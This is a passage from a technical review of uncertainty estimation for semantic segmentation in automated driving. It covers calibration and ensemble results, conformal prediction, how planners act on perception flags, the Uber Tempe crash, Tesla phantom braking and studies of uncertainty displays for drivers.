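
Replacing the linear layer with the more complex Mask2Former decoder improved the labels slightly but made the confidence values much less useful. DeiT III was the best calibrated of the four and by far the worst at segmentation.

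The ensemble ranked errors best, even though its ECE was 52.7%. Its confidence must have been much too low, because overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the share of wrong pixels (no confidence value exceeds 1), and a network with an average IoU of 73.9% classifies most pixels correctly. A monitor that only requires a ranking could use this ensemble as it is, but a planner that used the confidence values as probabilities would treat almost every prediction as unreliable.

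In *Semantic Prism*, Cai, Dong and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on real bad weather alone. They took networks trained on clear Cityscapes images and tested them on the 406 ACDC validation images without further training. Each cell gives the result on Cityscapes, then on ACDC, in per cent.

| Network | Average IoU | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDP | 79.1 / 51.2 | 1.5 / 12.6 | 94.4 / 71.1 |
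| Mask2Former | 77.9 / 49.7 | 1.8 / 9.7 | 94.6 / 89.7 |
| Semantic Prism | 72.1 / 46.9 | 0.4 / 8.5 | 94.5 / 89.0 |
| SegFormer-B0 | 71.1 / 46.5 | 1.1 / 10.6 | 93.4 / 84.1 |

DDP, which refines its label map in several steps, segmented best on both datasets. Its AUROC was close to the highest on Cityscapes but fell to 71.1% on ACDC, far below the others. DANet, an older network, had an average IoU of only 34.7% on ACDC but an AUROC of 88.3%. A manufacturer that chose DDP for its clear-weather results would get the least reliable warnings in bad weather, even though DDP's labels would still be the best.

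### Confident errors

A confident error is a wrong label with a high score. Fog can wash out a pedestrian's outline until the pixels look more like road than like any other class, and the network may then label them road with a score of 0.97. A monitor that flags scores below 0.9 would miss this error. The ACDC examples that Cai and colleagues published include confident errors that their risk score rates as low-risk.

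FPR@95 shows how common this is, and for the BRAVO winner it was 38.8%. Suppose 60 of every 1,000 pixels are wrong. A monitor that accepts 95% of the correct pixels would catch about 37 of the 60 wrong ones and miss 23, and it would also flag 47 correct ones. With the SegFormer baseline, whose FPR@95 was 71.9%, it would miss about 43 of the 60.

People can also alter an image deliberately so that a network makes a confident error. Vu and colleagues say that automated vehicles must withstand such attacks, but the 2024 test images didn't include any.

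### Ensembles and repeated sampling

The usual remedies average several outputs, in the hope that the outputs will disagree where the label is wrong. *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation* compared four alternatives to a single network on Cityscapes images with artificial fog and rain:

- The ensemble had ten output sections that shared one image encoder, which is cheaper than running ten complete networks.
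- Monte Carlo dropout made ten passes through one network with random parts switched off.
- Test-time augmentation ran the network on flipped and rescaled copies of the image.
- Evidential learning trained the network to predict in a single pass how much evidence it had for each class.

An attenuation coefficient β controls the synthetic fog in the images. *Rethinking Semi-supervised Segmentation Beyond Accuracy* explains that a higher β gives thicker fog. In the standard model of haze, a fraction exp(−βd) of an object's light reaches a camera at distance d. If β is 0.02 per metre, 37% of the light reaches a camera 50 metres away and 14% reaches one 100 metres away.

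| Method | Milliseconds per image | Average IoU, fog | ECE, fog | Errors flagged, fog | ECE, rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 59 | 54.0% | 3.1% | 80.1% | 5.1% |
| Evidential learning | 73 | 51.0% | 14.3% | 67.1% | 12.2% |
| Test-time augmentation | 203 | 56.5% | 7.5% | 77.4% | 0.8% |
| Ensemble | 315 | 51.1% | 4.8% | 89.5% | 7.1% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 656 | 54.5% | 5.7% | 81.4% | 5.3% |

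Only the ensemble flagged many more errors in fog than the single network did, but it took more than five times as long, segmented less well and had worse calibration. Monte Carlo dropout took eleven times as long as the single network but flagged only 1.3 points more errors in fog and fewer in rain. Test-time augmentation more than doubled the calibration error in fog but nearly eliminated it in rain, so a developer who tested it only in rain would draw the wrong conclusion about fog.

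The flagging rates look better than they are. The researchers flagged each pixel whose uncertainty was above the median for its image, so every method flagged half of all pixels, and random flags would have caught 50% of the errors. A planner could not use a monitor that flags half of every image. The running times were measured on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor, so they are a poor guide to how long the methods would take on a car's computer.

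Members of an ensemble can also share the same errors, and adding more members won't fix this. If they all learned from the same clear-weather images, they may all label the washed-out pedestrian as road, and their averaged prediction will be as confident as any single member's.

Ranking the pixels differently takes less computation. Cai and colleagues combined each pixel's uncertainty with the average over the surrounding 5-by-5 square and with the disagreement between two stages of their network. This raised AUROC from 89.0% to 90.8% on ACDC, but by less than 0.1 points on Cityscapes. It added 1.2 milliseconds to a network that took 635 milliseconds per image on the same type of processor. The disagreement term requires a two-stage network, but any network could use the neighbourhood average, which provided most of the small gain on Cityscapes.

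*Segment Anything with Robust Uncertainty-Accuracy Correlation* (2026) addresses the problem during training by generating images on which the model's uncertainty no longer correlates with its error. Its 23 test domains range from everyday objects to scientific images, so the evaluation isn't specific to driving.

### Recalibration

Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number, adds almost no computation while driving. With a temperature of 2, the coat pixel's logits of 4, 2 and 1 become 2, 1 and 0.5, and its top score falls from 0.844 to 0.629.

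In *DA-Cal*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how much temperature scaling helps on ACDC, using four segmentation methods that had already been adapted to unlabelled ACDC images. Their ECE weights every class equally, so their values aren't comparable with those of Cai and colleagues. For DAFormer, one of the four, the ECE was 22.8% without recalibration, 20.2% with a temperature chosen on Cityscapes and 17.7% with an ensemble. Across all four methods, the Cityscapes temperature removed 12 to 17% of the error and the ensemble removed 20 to 23%.

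Li and colleagues did better with a small network that sets a temperature for each pixel. During training, they use the adjusted scores as provisional labels for the ACDC images and make a trial update to a copy of the segmentation network. They then test the copy on images that combine parts of Cityscapes and ACDC scenes, and adjust the temperatures to improve its performance. This lowered DAFormer's ECE to 12.2% and reduced the error by 42 to 47% across the four methods.

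The small network also has to run in the car, but a second version adds no running time because it builds the correction into the segmentation network. In a test of the move from video-game streets to Cityscapes, the second version had an ECE of 6.0% and the first had 5.8%. Both need images of the new conditions during training, so a manufacturer can prepare them only for conditions it foresees, such as snow.

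### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a pixel's single label with a set of possible labels and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. For a 90% guarantee, a developer could take one random pixel from each of 99 labelled images and, for each pixel, compute 1 minus the softmax score of its true class. The 90th smallest of these values is the limit. If the limit is 0.80, the set for a new pixel contains every class with a softmax score of at least 0.20.

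For the coat pixel, with scores of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, the set contains only person. For a less certain pixel, with scores of 0.45 for person, 0.40 for rider and 0.15 for pole, the set contains person and rider. A monitor could flag any pixel whose set contains more than one class. This requires no extra passes through the network, only one comparison per class at each pixel.

The guarantee assumes that new pixels come from the same conditions as the calibration pixels. If the true class scored below 0.20 at a quarter of the pixels in fog, the sets would contain the right class only 75% of the time, and the monitor could not detect the drop. The pedestrian whom the network labels as road with a score of 0.97 gets a set containing only road, so the monitor raises no flag. Every network that Cai and colleagues tested on both datasets had at least five times as much calibration error on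 ACDC as on Cityscapes, so a limit chosen on Cityscapes would probably fail on ACDC.

Even in clear weather, the 90% guarantee is an average over all pixels. People cover so few pixels that the guarantee can hold while the prediction sets miss every person in the image. A developer can calibrate each class separately, given enough labelled examples of people. A developer could also set a separate limit for fog using labelled fog images, such as those in ACDC, but the car would then have to detect fog reliably and would still have no valid limit for conditions that nobody had labelled.

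## From flag to braking decision: estimating which perception errors matter

When a monitor flags a region, the planner can ignore the flag, slow down, leave more room around the region, treat it as occupied, check it with another sensor, or stop. It can't brake for every flag. In the MetaSeg tests, the stronger network would have produced about 21 flags per image, or 210 a second from a camera delivering 10 images a second. If each flagged segment lasts 4.4 frames, the average in the video-game footage, about 48 of those flags are new each second. If the planner braked at a mild 2 m/s² for half a second after each new flag, it would brake continuously, and a car travelling at 50 km/h would stop within 7 seconds.

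To limit unnecessary slowdowns to one every ten minutes, the planner would have to dismiss nearly all of the 29,000 or so new flags raised in that time. Many are easy to dismiss because they concern fragments of vegetation or a distant stretch of pavement. Picking out the few errors that make the planned path unsafe is harder.

### What a planner can do with a flag

The planner can reasonably ignore a flag when the planned path would be the same whatever the region contains, as with a flagged patch on the front of a building.

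Slowing down adds a few seconds to the trip and shortens the distance the car needs to stop. If a car brakes at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.5 seconds, it needs 23 metres to stop from 50 km/h but only 16 metres from 40 km/h.

Leaving more room is a suitable response when a segment has the right class but a doubtful outline. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) describes a system that uses semantic uncertainty to pick out possible unknown objects and geometric uncertainty to enlarge obstacles before the planner computes a path. Enlarging obstacles works only while the remaining gap is wide enough for the car. If a parked van leaves a gap of 2.6 metres, a car 1.9 metres wide still fits after the planner adds 0.3 metres to the van, but not after it adds 0.8 metres.

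Treating the region as occupied rules out every path through it. This is the safe choice for an object of unknown class, but the car will stop unnecessarily if the region is a shadow across the whole lane. Lidar could show that the shadow is not an obstacle but, like the depth check used with SAM 2, it could also miss a spill. Stopping is the last resort because it delays the car on a quiet street and creates a new hazard in a motorway lane.

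### How long the planner can wait

Suppose the car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, when the monitor flags a region 40 metres ahead. The stopping distance is the distance covered during the delay plus the braking distance:

13.9 × 0.5 + 13.9² / (2 × 6) = 7 + 16 = 23 metres

That leaves 17 metres, which the car covers in about 1.2 seconds. In that time the camera captures 12 more images, and an object that was 40 pixels tall grows to about 70. So the planner can wait for better evidence and still stop in time.

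The margin shrinks quickly at higher speeds or on slippery roads. At 70 km/h the car needs 41 metres to stop and should already be braking. On a slippery road that allows only 3 m/s², stopping from 50 km/h takes 39 metres, which leaves less than a tenth of a second before the car must brake.

Braking lightly while gathering images gives the car more time to decide. If the car holds its speed for one second while it gathers them, only 0.2 seconds remain for the decision. If it brakes at 2 m/s² during that second, 0.8 seconds remain, and a false alarm slows the car by only 7 km/h.

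Twelve images provide less evidence than twelve independent checks, because a network that labels a shadow as a person in one frame will probably do so in the next. Slow uncertainty methods also check fewer images in the available time. In 1.2 seconds, the ensemble from the fog and rain tests could process three images, and Monte Carlo dropout only one.

Processing camera images at higher resolution can make the driving decision worse. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (Cong and Luong, 2026) compares the driving decisions that followed when object detectors ran on recorded street scenes at low and full resolution. Where full resolution changed a decision's score, it made the score worse in 34 to 62% of cases, depending on the dataset, detector and planner. In one frame from nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, full resolution revealed a bus that the low-resolution detector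 had missed. The bus was outside the car's path, but the system misjudged its position from the single image and braked hard.

Using full resolution usually made no difference to the braking score. In one nuScenes test, it affected the score in only 273 of 3,376 frames. On a larger set of 850 scenes, always using full resolution did not reliably reduce braking errors. Using it only on the right frames, at most one in five, would have removed 31% of the total penalty, but picking those frames requires hindsight. Cong and Luong also trained methods to pick them in advance, but most lost their advantage once the comparison included the resources needed to run them.

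These results concern higher resolution in the same camera image, so a second sensor or a later frame might help more. Cong and Luong also scored one decision at a time against a fixed scene. In a closed-loop test, the car's actions change what happens next, so an early mistake can grow or be corrected.

### Comparing the plan in two scenes

*Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (Antonante, Veer and colleagues, 2023) proposes estimating which errors matter by testing the car's current plan both in the scene the perception system reported and in an alternative scene that allows for the detected error. The method raises an alarm only if the plan is much riskier in the alternative scene.

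The method has four steps:

1. A failure monitor finds an inconsistency. For example, radar detects an obstacle ahead, but the camera does not, and the perception system has discarded the radar detection.
2. A scene generator puts the obstacle back. Radar measures position and speed but may not reveal the class, so the generator produces several plausible scenes, with a car, a cyclist or a pedestrian in that place.
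3. A prediction network samples many possible futures for the reported scene and for the plausible ones, assuming that the car follows its current plan. Each future gets a cost, which is higher when the car comes closer to a collision.
4. A risk estimator compares the two sets of costs.

Let A be the cost of a future in the reported scene and B the cost of a future in the plausible scenes. The estimator first chooses a threshold θ such that a share p of the reported scene's futures cost θ or less. The relative scenario risk is then

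R = Pr(B > θ | A ≤ θ)

This is the probability that a plausible scene is riskier than θ when the reported scene is not. θ comes from the reported scene, so it adapts to the situation. In a traffic jam, for example, cars are always close together, so closeness alone does not trigger an alarm.

A and B are related, since most of the scene is the same in both, but the program samples them separately and can't observe how they vary together. Antonante and colleagues get around this with copulas, functions that describe how two random quantities depend on each other. If v is the share of the plausible scenes' futures that cost θ or less, then whatever the dependence,

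R ≥ 1 − min(p, v) / p

The samples give only estimates of θ and v, so the method adds a safety margin ε to p when it looks up θ, and to the measured v. The margin is ε = √(ln(2/α) / 2n), where n is the number of samples and 1 − α is the desired confidence. With 1,000 samples and 90% confidence, ε is 0.039.

Suppose p is 0.95. The padded share is 0.989, so θ is the 989th lowest of the 1,000 costs in the reported scene. If 30 of the 1,000 costs in the plausible scenes are at or below θ, v is at most 0.03 + 0.039 = 0.069, and R is at least 1 − 0.069 / 0.95 = 0.93. This bound exceeds the alarm threshold of 0.9 used in the experiments, so the method raises an alarm. If 100 costs are at or below θ, the bound is only 0.85, so the method raises no alarm.

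### Results on 100 simulated scenarios

Antonante and colleagues tested the risk estimator on nuPlan, a set of recorded drives with a simulator. They designed 100 scenarios by hand and inserted perception errors: 35 with a missed obstacle, 30 with an obstacle that did not exist, 30 with a wrong speed, size, direction or traffic light, and 5 with a wrong estimate of the car's own position. The simulated car then drove using the faulty information and collided in 24 scenarios. They checked whether each method raised an alarm in those 24 and not in the other 76.

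One baseline compared the probability of a collision in the two scenes. The other, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, assumed the worst case, with the car and the other road users all steering towards a collision. Most of the counts below follow from the published rates.

| Method | Collisions with an alarm (of 24) | False alarms (of 76) | F1 | Median warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative scenario risk, p = 0.99 | 22 | 5 | 0.86 | 3.0 s |
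| Relative scenario risk, p = 0.95 | 23 | 11 | 0.79 | 3.6 s |
| Collision probability | 22 | 57 | 0.43 | 3.5 s |
| Hamilton-Jacobi reachability | 23 | 71 | 0.39 | 5.8 s |

The new method has twice the F1 score of the better baseline, but the baselines are weak. A monitor that raised an alarm in every scenario would catch all 24 collisions with 76 false alarms, and its F1 would be 0.39, the same as the better baseline's. The new method's low number of false alarms is more impressive than the comparison, because every scenario contained at least one perception error and the estimator correctly dismissed most of the errors that did not lead to a collision.

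At p = 0.99, the alarms came an average of 4.7 seconds before the collision, but the median was 3.0 seconds, so a few very early alarms raise the average. At 50 km/h, a car must start to respond about 1.7 seconds before it would reach an obstacle. The typical alarm therefore leaves enough time to stop, even after the 0.29-second calculation.

The guarantee does not seem to cover the best setting, p = 0.99. Adding the margin of 0.039 gives a padded share of 1.029, and no cost can exceed 102.9% of the samples. Under the published formula, the bound on R would then be 0 and the alarm could never go off. The software presumably handles this case differently, perhaps by using the highest sampled cost as θ. The formula would need about 15,000 samples to work at p = 0.99, so the results at p = 0.95 better show what the method can do with its guarantee.

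A larger gap is that the experiments did not include a real failure monitor. Antonante and colleagues made the plausible scenes by adding small random errors to the ground truth, such as 0.2 metres of noise in each position, so the risk estimator always received a nearly correct alternative. A real monitor would miss some errors and propose wrong alternatives for others. The simulation was closed-loop, but the car did not brake or otherwise respond to the alarms, so the results show that the method can predict collisions but not that it can prevent them. The researchers left a closed-loop test of the complete monitor to future work.

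### What segment estimates would need

The method starts from an identified failure, whereas a segment quality estimate is only a number attached to a patch of the image. A developer who wanted to connect them would have to add four things:

- The type of error. A low rating could mean that the segment is false, has the wrong class or has a poor outline, and each calls for a different alternative scene.
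- The object's position, size and speed on the road. These require distance measurements and tracking.
- Possible contents. A pixel with scores of 0.45 for person, 0.40 for rider and 0.15 for pole suggests three alternatives, but an unknown object has no class on the list.
- The probability that the alternative is true.

The system should estimate the risk to the plan as if the candidate were real and then weight the result by this probability, rather than put the probability into the scene generator. Suppose MetaFusion proposes a candidate with a 40% chance of being a real pedestrian in the car's path. If the generator puts the pedestrian into 40% of the plausible scenes, only a little over 40% of the futures can be much riskier than before, which is too few to reach an alarm threshold of 0.9.

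Weighing a possible collision against an unnecessary stop requires well-calibrated estimates of small probabilities. If hitting a person is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary stop, stopping is justified whenever the chance of hitting someone is above about 0.1%. The calibration tests on Cityscapes and ACDC averaged over all pixels, most of them easy, so they are weak evidence of whether an estimate of 0.1% for a pedestrian is right. Calibration matters less for lighter responses such as slowing down, because a mistake does less harm.

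MetaSeg also supplies the less useful type of error, false detections, because it rates predicted segments. If a "person" segment is false, the alternative scene is an empty road, which is usually less risky than the reported scene. The method therefore raises no alarm, and the car keeps braking for a person who isn't there. To avoid this, the planner would have to determine with very high confidence whether braking is still necessary in the alternative scene. The alternatives that do raise alarms contain an extra obstacle, and those have to come from MetaFusion, a detector of unknown objects, or another sensor.

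### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car had a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and was travelling at 71 km/h when it detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. But the software never classified her as a pedestrian, and it predicted her path wrongly until the last moment.

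| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
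| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the software ignored the object's earlier positions. It then assumed a typical goal for the new class, such as following the lane for a bicycle, and treated "other" objects as stationary. The pedestrian's movement would have predicted her path better than any of the labels. At an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 m/s, she would have moved 3.6 metres sideways, about the width of a lane, between 5.2 and 2.6 seconds before impact.

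The segment tracking that Maag and colleagues used with MetaSeg has a similar weakness. It matches segments only within a class, so an object whose label changes gets a new identity and loses its history. A monitor for driving should keep the history and treat the change of label as evidence that the label may be unreliable.

The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but suppressed braking for one second. Uber had built in this pause, called action suppression, because it was concerned that false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. During the pause, the system was supposed to verify the hazard and look for another path, or the operator was supposed to take over, but the system gave no alert when the pause began. When it ended, the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision. In that situation, the system was designed to sound an alert and slow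 the car gradually rather than brake as hard as possible to soften the impact. The car hit the woman at 63 km/h.

Removing the pause alone would probably not have saved her. The system limited braking to 7 m/s² and let it increase by 5 m/s² per second, so full braking would have taken 1.4 seconds to build up, longer than the time left. A rough calculation with these limits gives an impact speed of 50 to 55 km/h even if braking had started at once. The decisive delay came earlier, during the four seconds when the software had detected her but did not predict that she would cross.

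The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. She looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the collision. Contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators. Uber's system also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving. In a Volvo simulation, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors.

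After the crash, Uber removed the pause, quadrupled the limit on how quickly braking can build up, and kept an object's history when its class changed. In Uber's simulation, the revised software braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the crash. Uber reported no increase in false alarms without the pause, but by then it was testing at no more than 40 km/h on a one-mile loop, so the result may not hold at the 72 km/h it had used in earlier tests.

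### Unexpected braking in Teslas

Uber had tried to avoid false braking, and a US investigation of Tesla gives some idea of its consequences. Drivers complained that their cars slowed down for no apparent reason while adaptive cruise control, Autopilot or Full Self-Driving was on. The investigation (PE22002) covered 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022. The road safety agency NHTSA (2026) closed it on 29 June 2026, more than four years after opening it.

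NHTSA lists about 25,900 incidents after removing duplicates. In a typical complaint, a car travelling at motorway speed lost 16 to 32 km/h within one to three seconds. Many drivers described sunny weather with shadows on the road, and they usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. The agency identified no collisions.

If a car loses 24 km/h over two seconds, a following car that holds its speed gets 6.7 metres closer in that time. At 110 km/h, a driver who keeps a one-second gap is about 30 metres behind and still has time to react. A tailgating driver has much less room, and a full stop would be far more dangerous than the partial slowdowns in the complaints.

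Part of the pattern in Tesla's data matched its switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. This is consistent with radar having helped to dismiss false obstacles, but NHTSA does not identify a cause or mention segmentation. Tesla released software updates aimed at the problem in February and March 2022. Reported incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Complaints had also risen with media coverage, so they are an imperfect measure of how often the braking occurred. NHTSA closed the inquiry because the demonstrated hazard was low, but it states that this does not rule out a safety defect.

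The two cases suggest that a planner should respond early and mildly rather than wait for certainty. The Teslas' slowdowns annoyed and frightened drivers but caused no known collisions, whereas the software in Tempe waited until only an extreme manoeuvre could help. The comparison is limited because the Tesla drivers could override the braking by pressing the accelerator. A driverless car has nobody to do this, so it needs its own way to recover from a false alarm, such as speeding up again once another sensor finds the lane clear.

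### Giving uncertainty to the planner

A planner can take uncertainty into account whenever it chooses a path, instead of waiting for an alarm. *UncAD* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) does this for the road layout. It builds on VAD and SparseDrive, two end-to-end driving networks that turn camera images into a planned path within one trained system. Both networks map lane markings and road edges as an intermediate step. UncAD adds an uncertainty to each map point, using a separate scale b for each coordinate, where a larger b means a less certain position.

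UncAD then checks each candidate path against the map. For a path point at distance d from a predicted road edge along one coordinate, the score is

log(2b) + d / b

A lower score means a higher risk. If the path passes 1 metre from an edge whose b is 0.1 metres, the score is 8.4. If b is 0.5 metres, the score falls to 2.0, because the real edge could easily lie on the path. With a threshold of 4, UncAD would reject the path only in the second case, by setting its rating to 0.

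On nuScenes, adding UncAD to VAD lowered the collision rate of the planned paths from 0.23% to 0.17% and the rate at which they left the drivable area from 1.39% to 0.80%. With a final check for collisions only, the collision rate was 0.18% and the drivable-area rate was 1.06%. Adding map uncertainty to that check barely changed the collision rate but lowered the drivable-area rate to 0.80%. Map uncertainty therefore helped mainly with staying on the road, especially in turns. In the first second of the planned path, however, the collision rate rose from 0.07% to 0.10%.

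These results come from recorded drives, in which other road users can't react to the car and its errors don't affect what happens next. Two other experiments used simulators. In *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026) passed uncertainty about each object's class to the prediction and planning software. In closed-loop nuPlan tests, this system handled complex scenarios better than one that passed on less uncertainty. The system in *Not All Uncertainty Matters*, which enlarges uncertain obstacles, runs in the CARLA driving simulator.

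The closest match to segmentation is *SUPER-AD* (2025), which labels a bird's-eye view of the road, estimates the uncertainty of those labels and steers the planned path away from uncertain areas. In a published example with severe weather, the path avoids an area that the path planned without uncertainty enters. *SUPER-AD* also claims that segmentation uncertainty worked better than map uncertainty of the kind UncAD uses, but this is weak evidence because the sentence appears to swap the names of the two versions.

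None of these systems gives the planner a quality estimate for each camera segment. UncAD rates map points, Shah and colleagues pass on the uncertainty of detected objects, and *SUPER-AD* works with areas of a bird's-eye view. A short search found no closed-loop test of segment-level estimates, though one may exist. *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?* (2025) addresses the wider question, which can be tested experimentally.

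### End-to-end driving networks

An end-to-end network does not have to divide a camera image into labelled segments, and without segments MetaSeg has nothing to rate. Most end-to-end systems still have stages for perception, prediction and planning, according to Yang and colleagues, but the stages exchange internal features instead of a finished list of objects.

A developer could train the driving network to produce a segmentation as an extra output, but a flag on that output would be hard to interpret because the planning stage may not depend on the flagged segment. The network could label a pedestrian correctly and still plan a path through them, or miss the pedestrian in the segmentation and brake anyway. A separate segmentation network would keep the two outputs separate and could check the finished path for possible obstacles, but it would require more computation.

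Uncertainty can also apply to the whole scene. *DriveMind* (2026) describes a driving system that keeps several weighted interpretations of the scene and measures uncertainty by the entropy of the weights. Two equally weighted interpretations give the same entropy whether they differ over a pedestrian who may step into the road or a parked car that may pull out behind the vehicle. The planner would still have to compare the consequences of each interpretation, much as Antonante and colleagues compare the plan in two scenes.

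Good results on recordings are also a poor predictor of how well these networks drive. *MAPLE* (2026) lists path errors and driving scores for Bench2Drive, a benchmark of 220 short routes in CARLA. The path error is the average distance between the planned path and the recorded one over two seconds, and the driving score comes from closed-loop tests.

| Network | Path error on recordings | Driving score | Routes completed successfully |
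|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD-Base | 0.73 m | 45.8 | 16.4% |
| ThinkTwice | 0.95 m | 62.4 | 31.2% |
| DriveAdapter | 1.01 m | 64.2 | 33.1% |
| TCP-traj | 1.70 m | 59.9 | 30.0% |

UniAD-Base has the smallest path error but the lowest driving score. Part of the difference may come from the inputs, since the other three networks receive a target point to drive towards, while UniAD-Base receives only a navigation command such as "turn left".

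VAD, one of the networks that UncAD improved on recordings, also has trouble in closed loop. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) reports 117 collisions for it on the 220 routes. The paper adds a conventional planning layer after the network, without retraining the network. The layer generates several variations of the proposed path, discards those that come too close to the predicted positions of other road users, and falls back on the centre of the route if none is left. Collisions fell to 97, and the driving score rose from 42.3 to 55.9. Such a layer would be well suited to using flags from a separate segmentation network, since it could treat a flagged region in the car's path as an obstacle. The published version checks only the road users in its input, so a pedestrian missing from that input would not affect its choice of path.

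## Showing drivers what the car is unsure of

In a car with a driver, the system can also pass its flags to the driver. A display, such as a bar that grows as the system becomes less certain, informs them before anything has gone wrong and lets them decide whether to look up, whereas an alarm means they must act immediately. Experiments with displays mostly measure trust, gaze and mental effort, while experiments with alarms measure how many seconds people need to take over.

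### Trust calibration and the first displays

Trust is calibrated when people rely on a system as much as its performance warrants. Suppose a car recognises nearly every pedestrian in sunshine but misses one in five in fog. A driver with calibrated trust would be much more prepared to take over in fog. More trust is not always better, so a rise in trust on a questionnaire doesn't by itself show that a display helped.

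In 2013, Helldin and colleagues tested a display of seven bars that filled up as the automation's confidence rose, like the signal bars on a phone. Participants used a simulated Level 2 car in varying weather. Those who saw the bars took control sooner but trusted the automation less. Gerber, Schroeter and colleagues report in *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs* (2024) that Helldin's team considered the lower trust better calibrated.

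In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013) found the opposite effect on trust. Their display showed a confused face with open palms when the automation reached its limits. In the simulator, drivers who saw it trusted the system more and took over with more time left before a collision.

*Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction* (Jansen, Colley and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the bars may have lowered trust because they did not show what was causing the uncertainty. That can't be the whole explanation, because a confused face doesn't show the cause either. Perhaps the bars constantly reminded drivers of the system's weaknesses, while the face appeared only when the system reached its limits, and its absence reassured them. In both experiments, drivers who saw the display took over earlier, which matters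 more for safety than the trust ratings.

In *Automation Transparency* (2019), Kunze and colleagues displayed uncertainty as a heartbeat that sped up as simulated fog thickened. Drivers adjusted their gaze to the level of uncertainty and took over more safely, but the display also increased their workload and disrupted their other tasks. Gerber and colleagues point out that this could lead people to switch it off.

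### Uncertainty bars beside a video

At Level 3, drivers may watch a video while the system drives, so a display has to compete with it for their attention. Gerber and colleagues tested this in a simulator with 215 licensed drivers, who watched short documentaries on a head-up display for about 14 minutes while the car appeared to drive itself through a real city.

The first group saw only the documentaries. The second also saw coloured bars beside the picture that grew and turned from green to red as uncertainty rose. For the third, a "check environment" message replaced the picture when uncertainty was high, while the sound continued. The fourth had both the bars and the message. The table shows the average time each group spent looking at the video area, based on the 209 participants with usable gaze data.

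| Group | Whole drive | During high uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Video only | 473 s | 44 s |
| Bars | 512 s | 46 s |
| Interruptions | 376 s | 25 s |
| Bars and interruptions | 355 s | 23 s |

The bars alone did not draw attention back to the road. The group with the bars looked at the video area for 39 seconds longer than the video-only group, though the difference was not statistically significant. Even when the bars were red, the two groups looked at the video area for about the same time.

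Interruptions reduced total viewing time by 97 seconds. Combining them with the bars reduced it by 119 seconds, which was not significantly different from interruptions alone. Most of the reduction came while the video was playing normally, because participants kept checking the road between interruptions. Gerber and colleagues judged from heat maps of participants' gaze that the combined group looked at hazards sooner, but this is weaker evidence than the measured times.

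The interruptions did not significantly affect usability ratings or how much participants remembered of the documentaries. They also did not help participants notice more of the special signs along the road or spot them faster. Drivers who look at the road more often may therefore not notice more of what matters. The published results include no take-over times.

The uncertainty signal came from human ratings, not from a perception system. Eighteen specialists watched the recorded drive and rated its difficulty by turning a mouse wheel, and the researchers averaged their ratings. Segment quality estimates would change much faster and would often be wrong, so a display based on them might work less well.

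### Showing the segmentation itself

A bar shows that the system is uncertain, but not where the problem is. A segmentation overlay colours the objects the network has recognised, so people can compare the colours with the street.

Colley, Eder and colleagues (2021) tested such overlays in two online video studies, reported in *Effects of Semantic Segmentation Visualization on Trust, Situation Awareness, and Cognitive Load*. In the first, 32 people watched 50-second rides through a simulated city in which the colours were always correct. The overlay appeared either on a tablet in the car or directly on the objects, as if projected onto the windscreen. When the windscreen version coloured both road users and signs, participants felt more aware of the situation than with no overlay. They also trusted the car more than with either tablet version, and found the windscreen version less mentally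 demanding. The gain in trust over no overlay was not quite statistically significant.

In the second study, 41 people watched a real ride through Ulm, Germany, with and without an overlay from a network trained on Cityscapes. This time the colours flickered and were sometimes wrong. Participants rated their own awareness higher with the overlay (16.6 without, 21.0 with), but their trust hardly changed (3.31 without, 3.32 with). Mental load and usability did not change significantly.

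Average trust did not change, but that does not mean trust was well calibrated. One participant said the overlay "made me realize, how bad the recognition still works" and admitted trusting the car too much without it. Yet on average, participants rated the car's recognition more highly when they could see the overlay, errors included.

Seeing the overlay repeatedly may also increase trust. Jansen and colleagues showed 50 people in the United States two eight-minute rides a day for three days. Colours marked vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and traffic signs, and icons above pedestrians showed whether the system expected them to cross. On a five-point scale, average trust rose from 3.43 on the first day to 3.92 on the third. Perceived safety also rose, while mental workload and self-rated awareness did not change significantly.

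Everyone in the study saw the overlay, so the higher trust may have come from getting used to the rides. The researchers had also added the colours to recorded drives, so a pedestrian missing from the overlay had no effect on how the car drove. Viewers could have concluded that recognition errors are harmless, which would be a dangerous belief for anyone supervising a real car.

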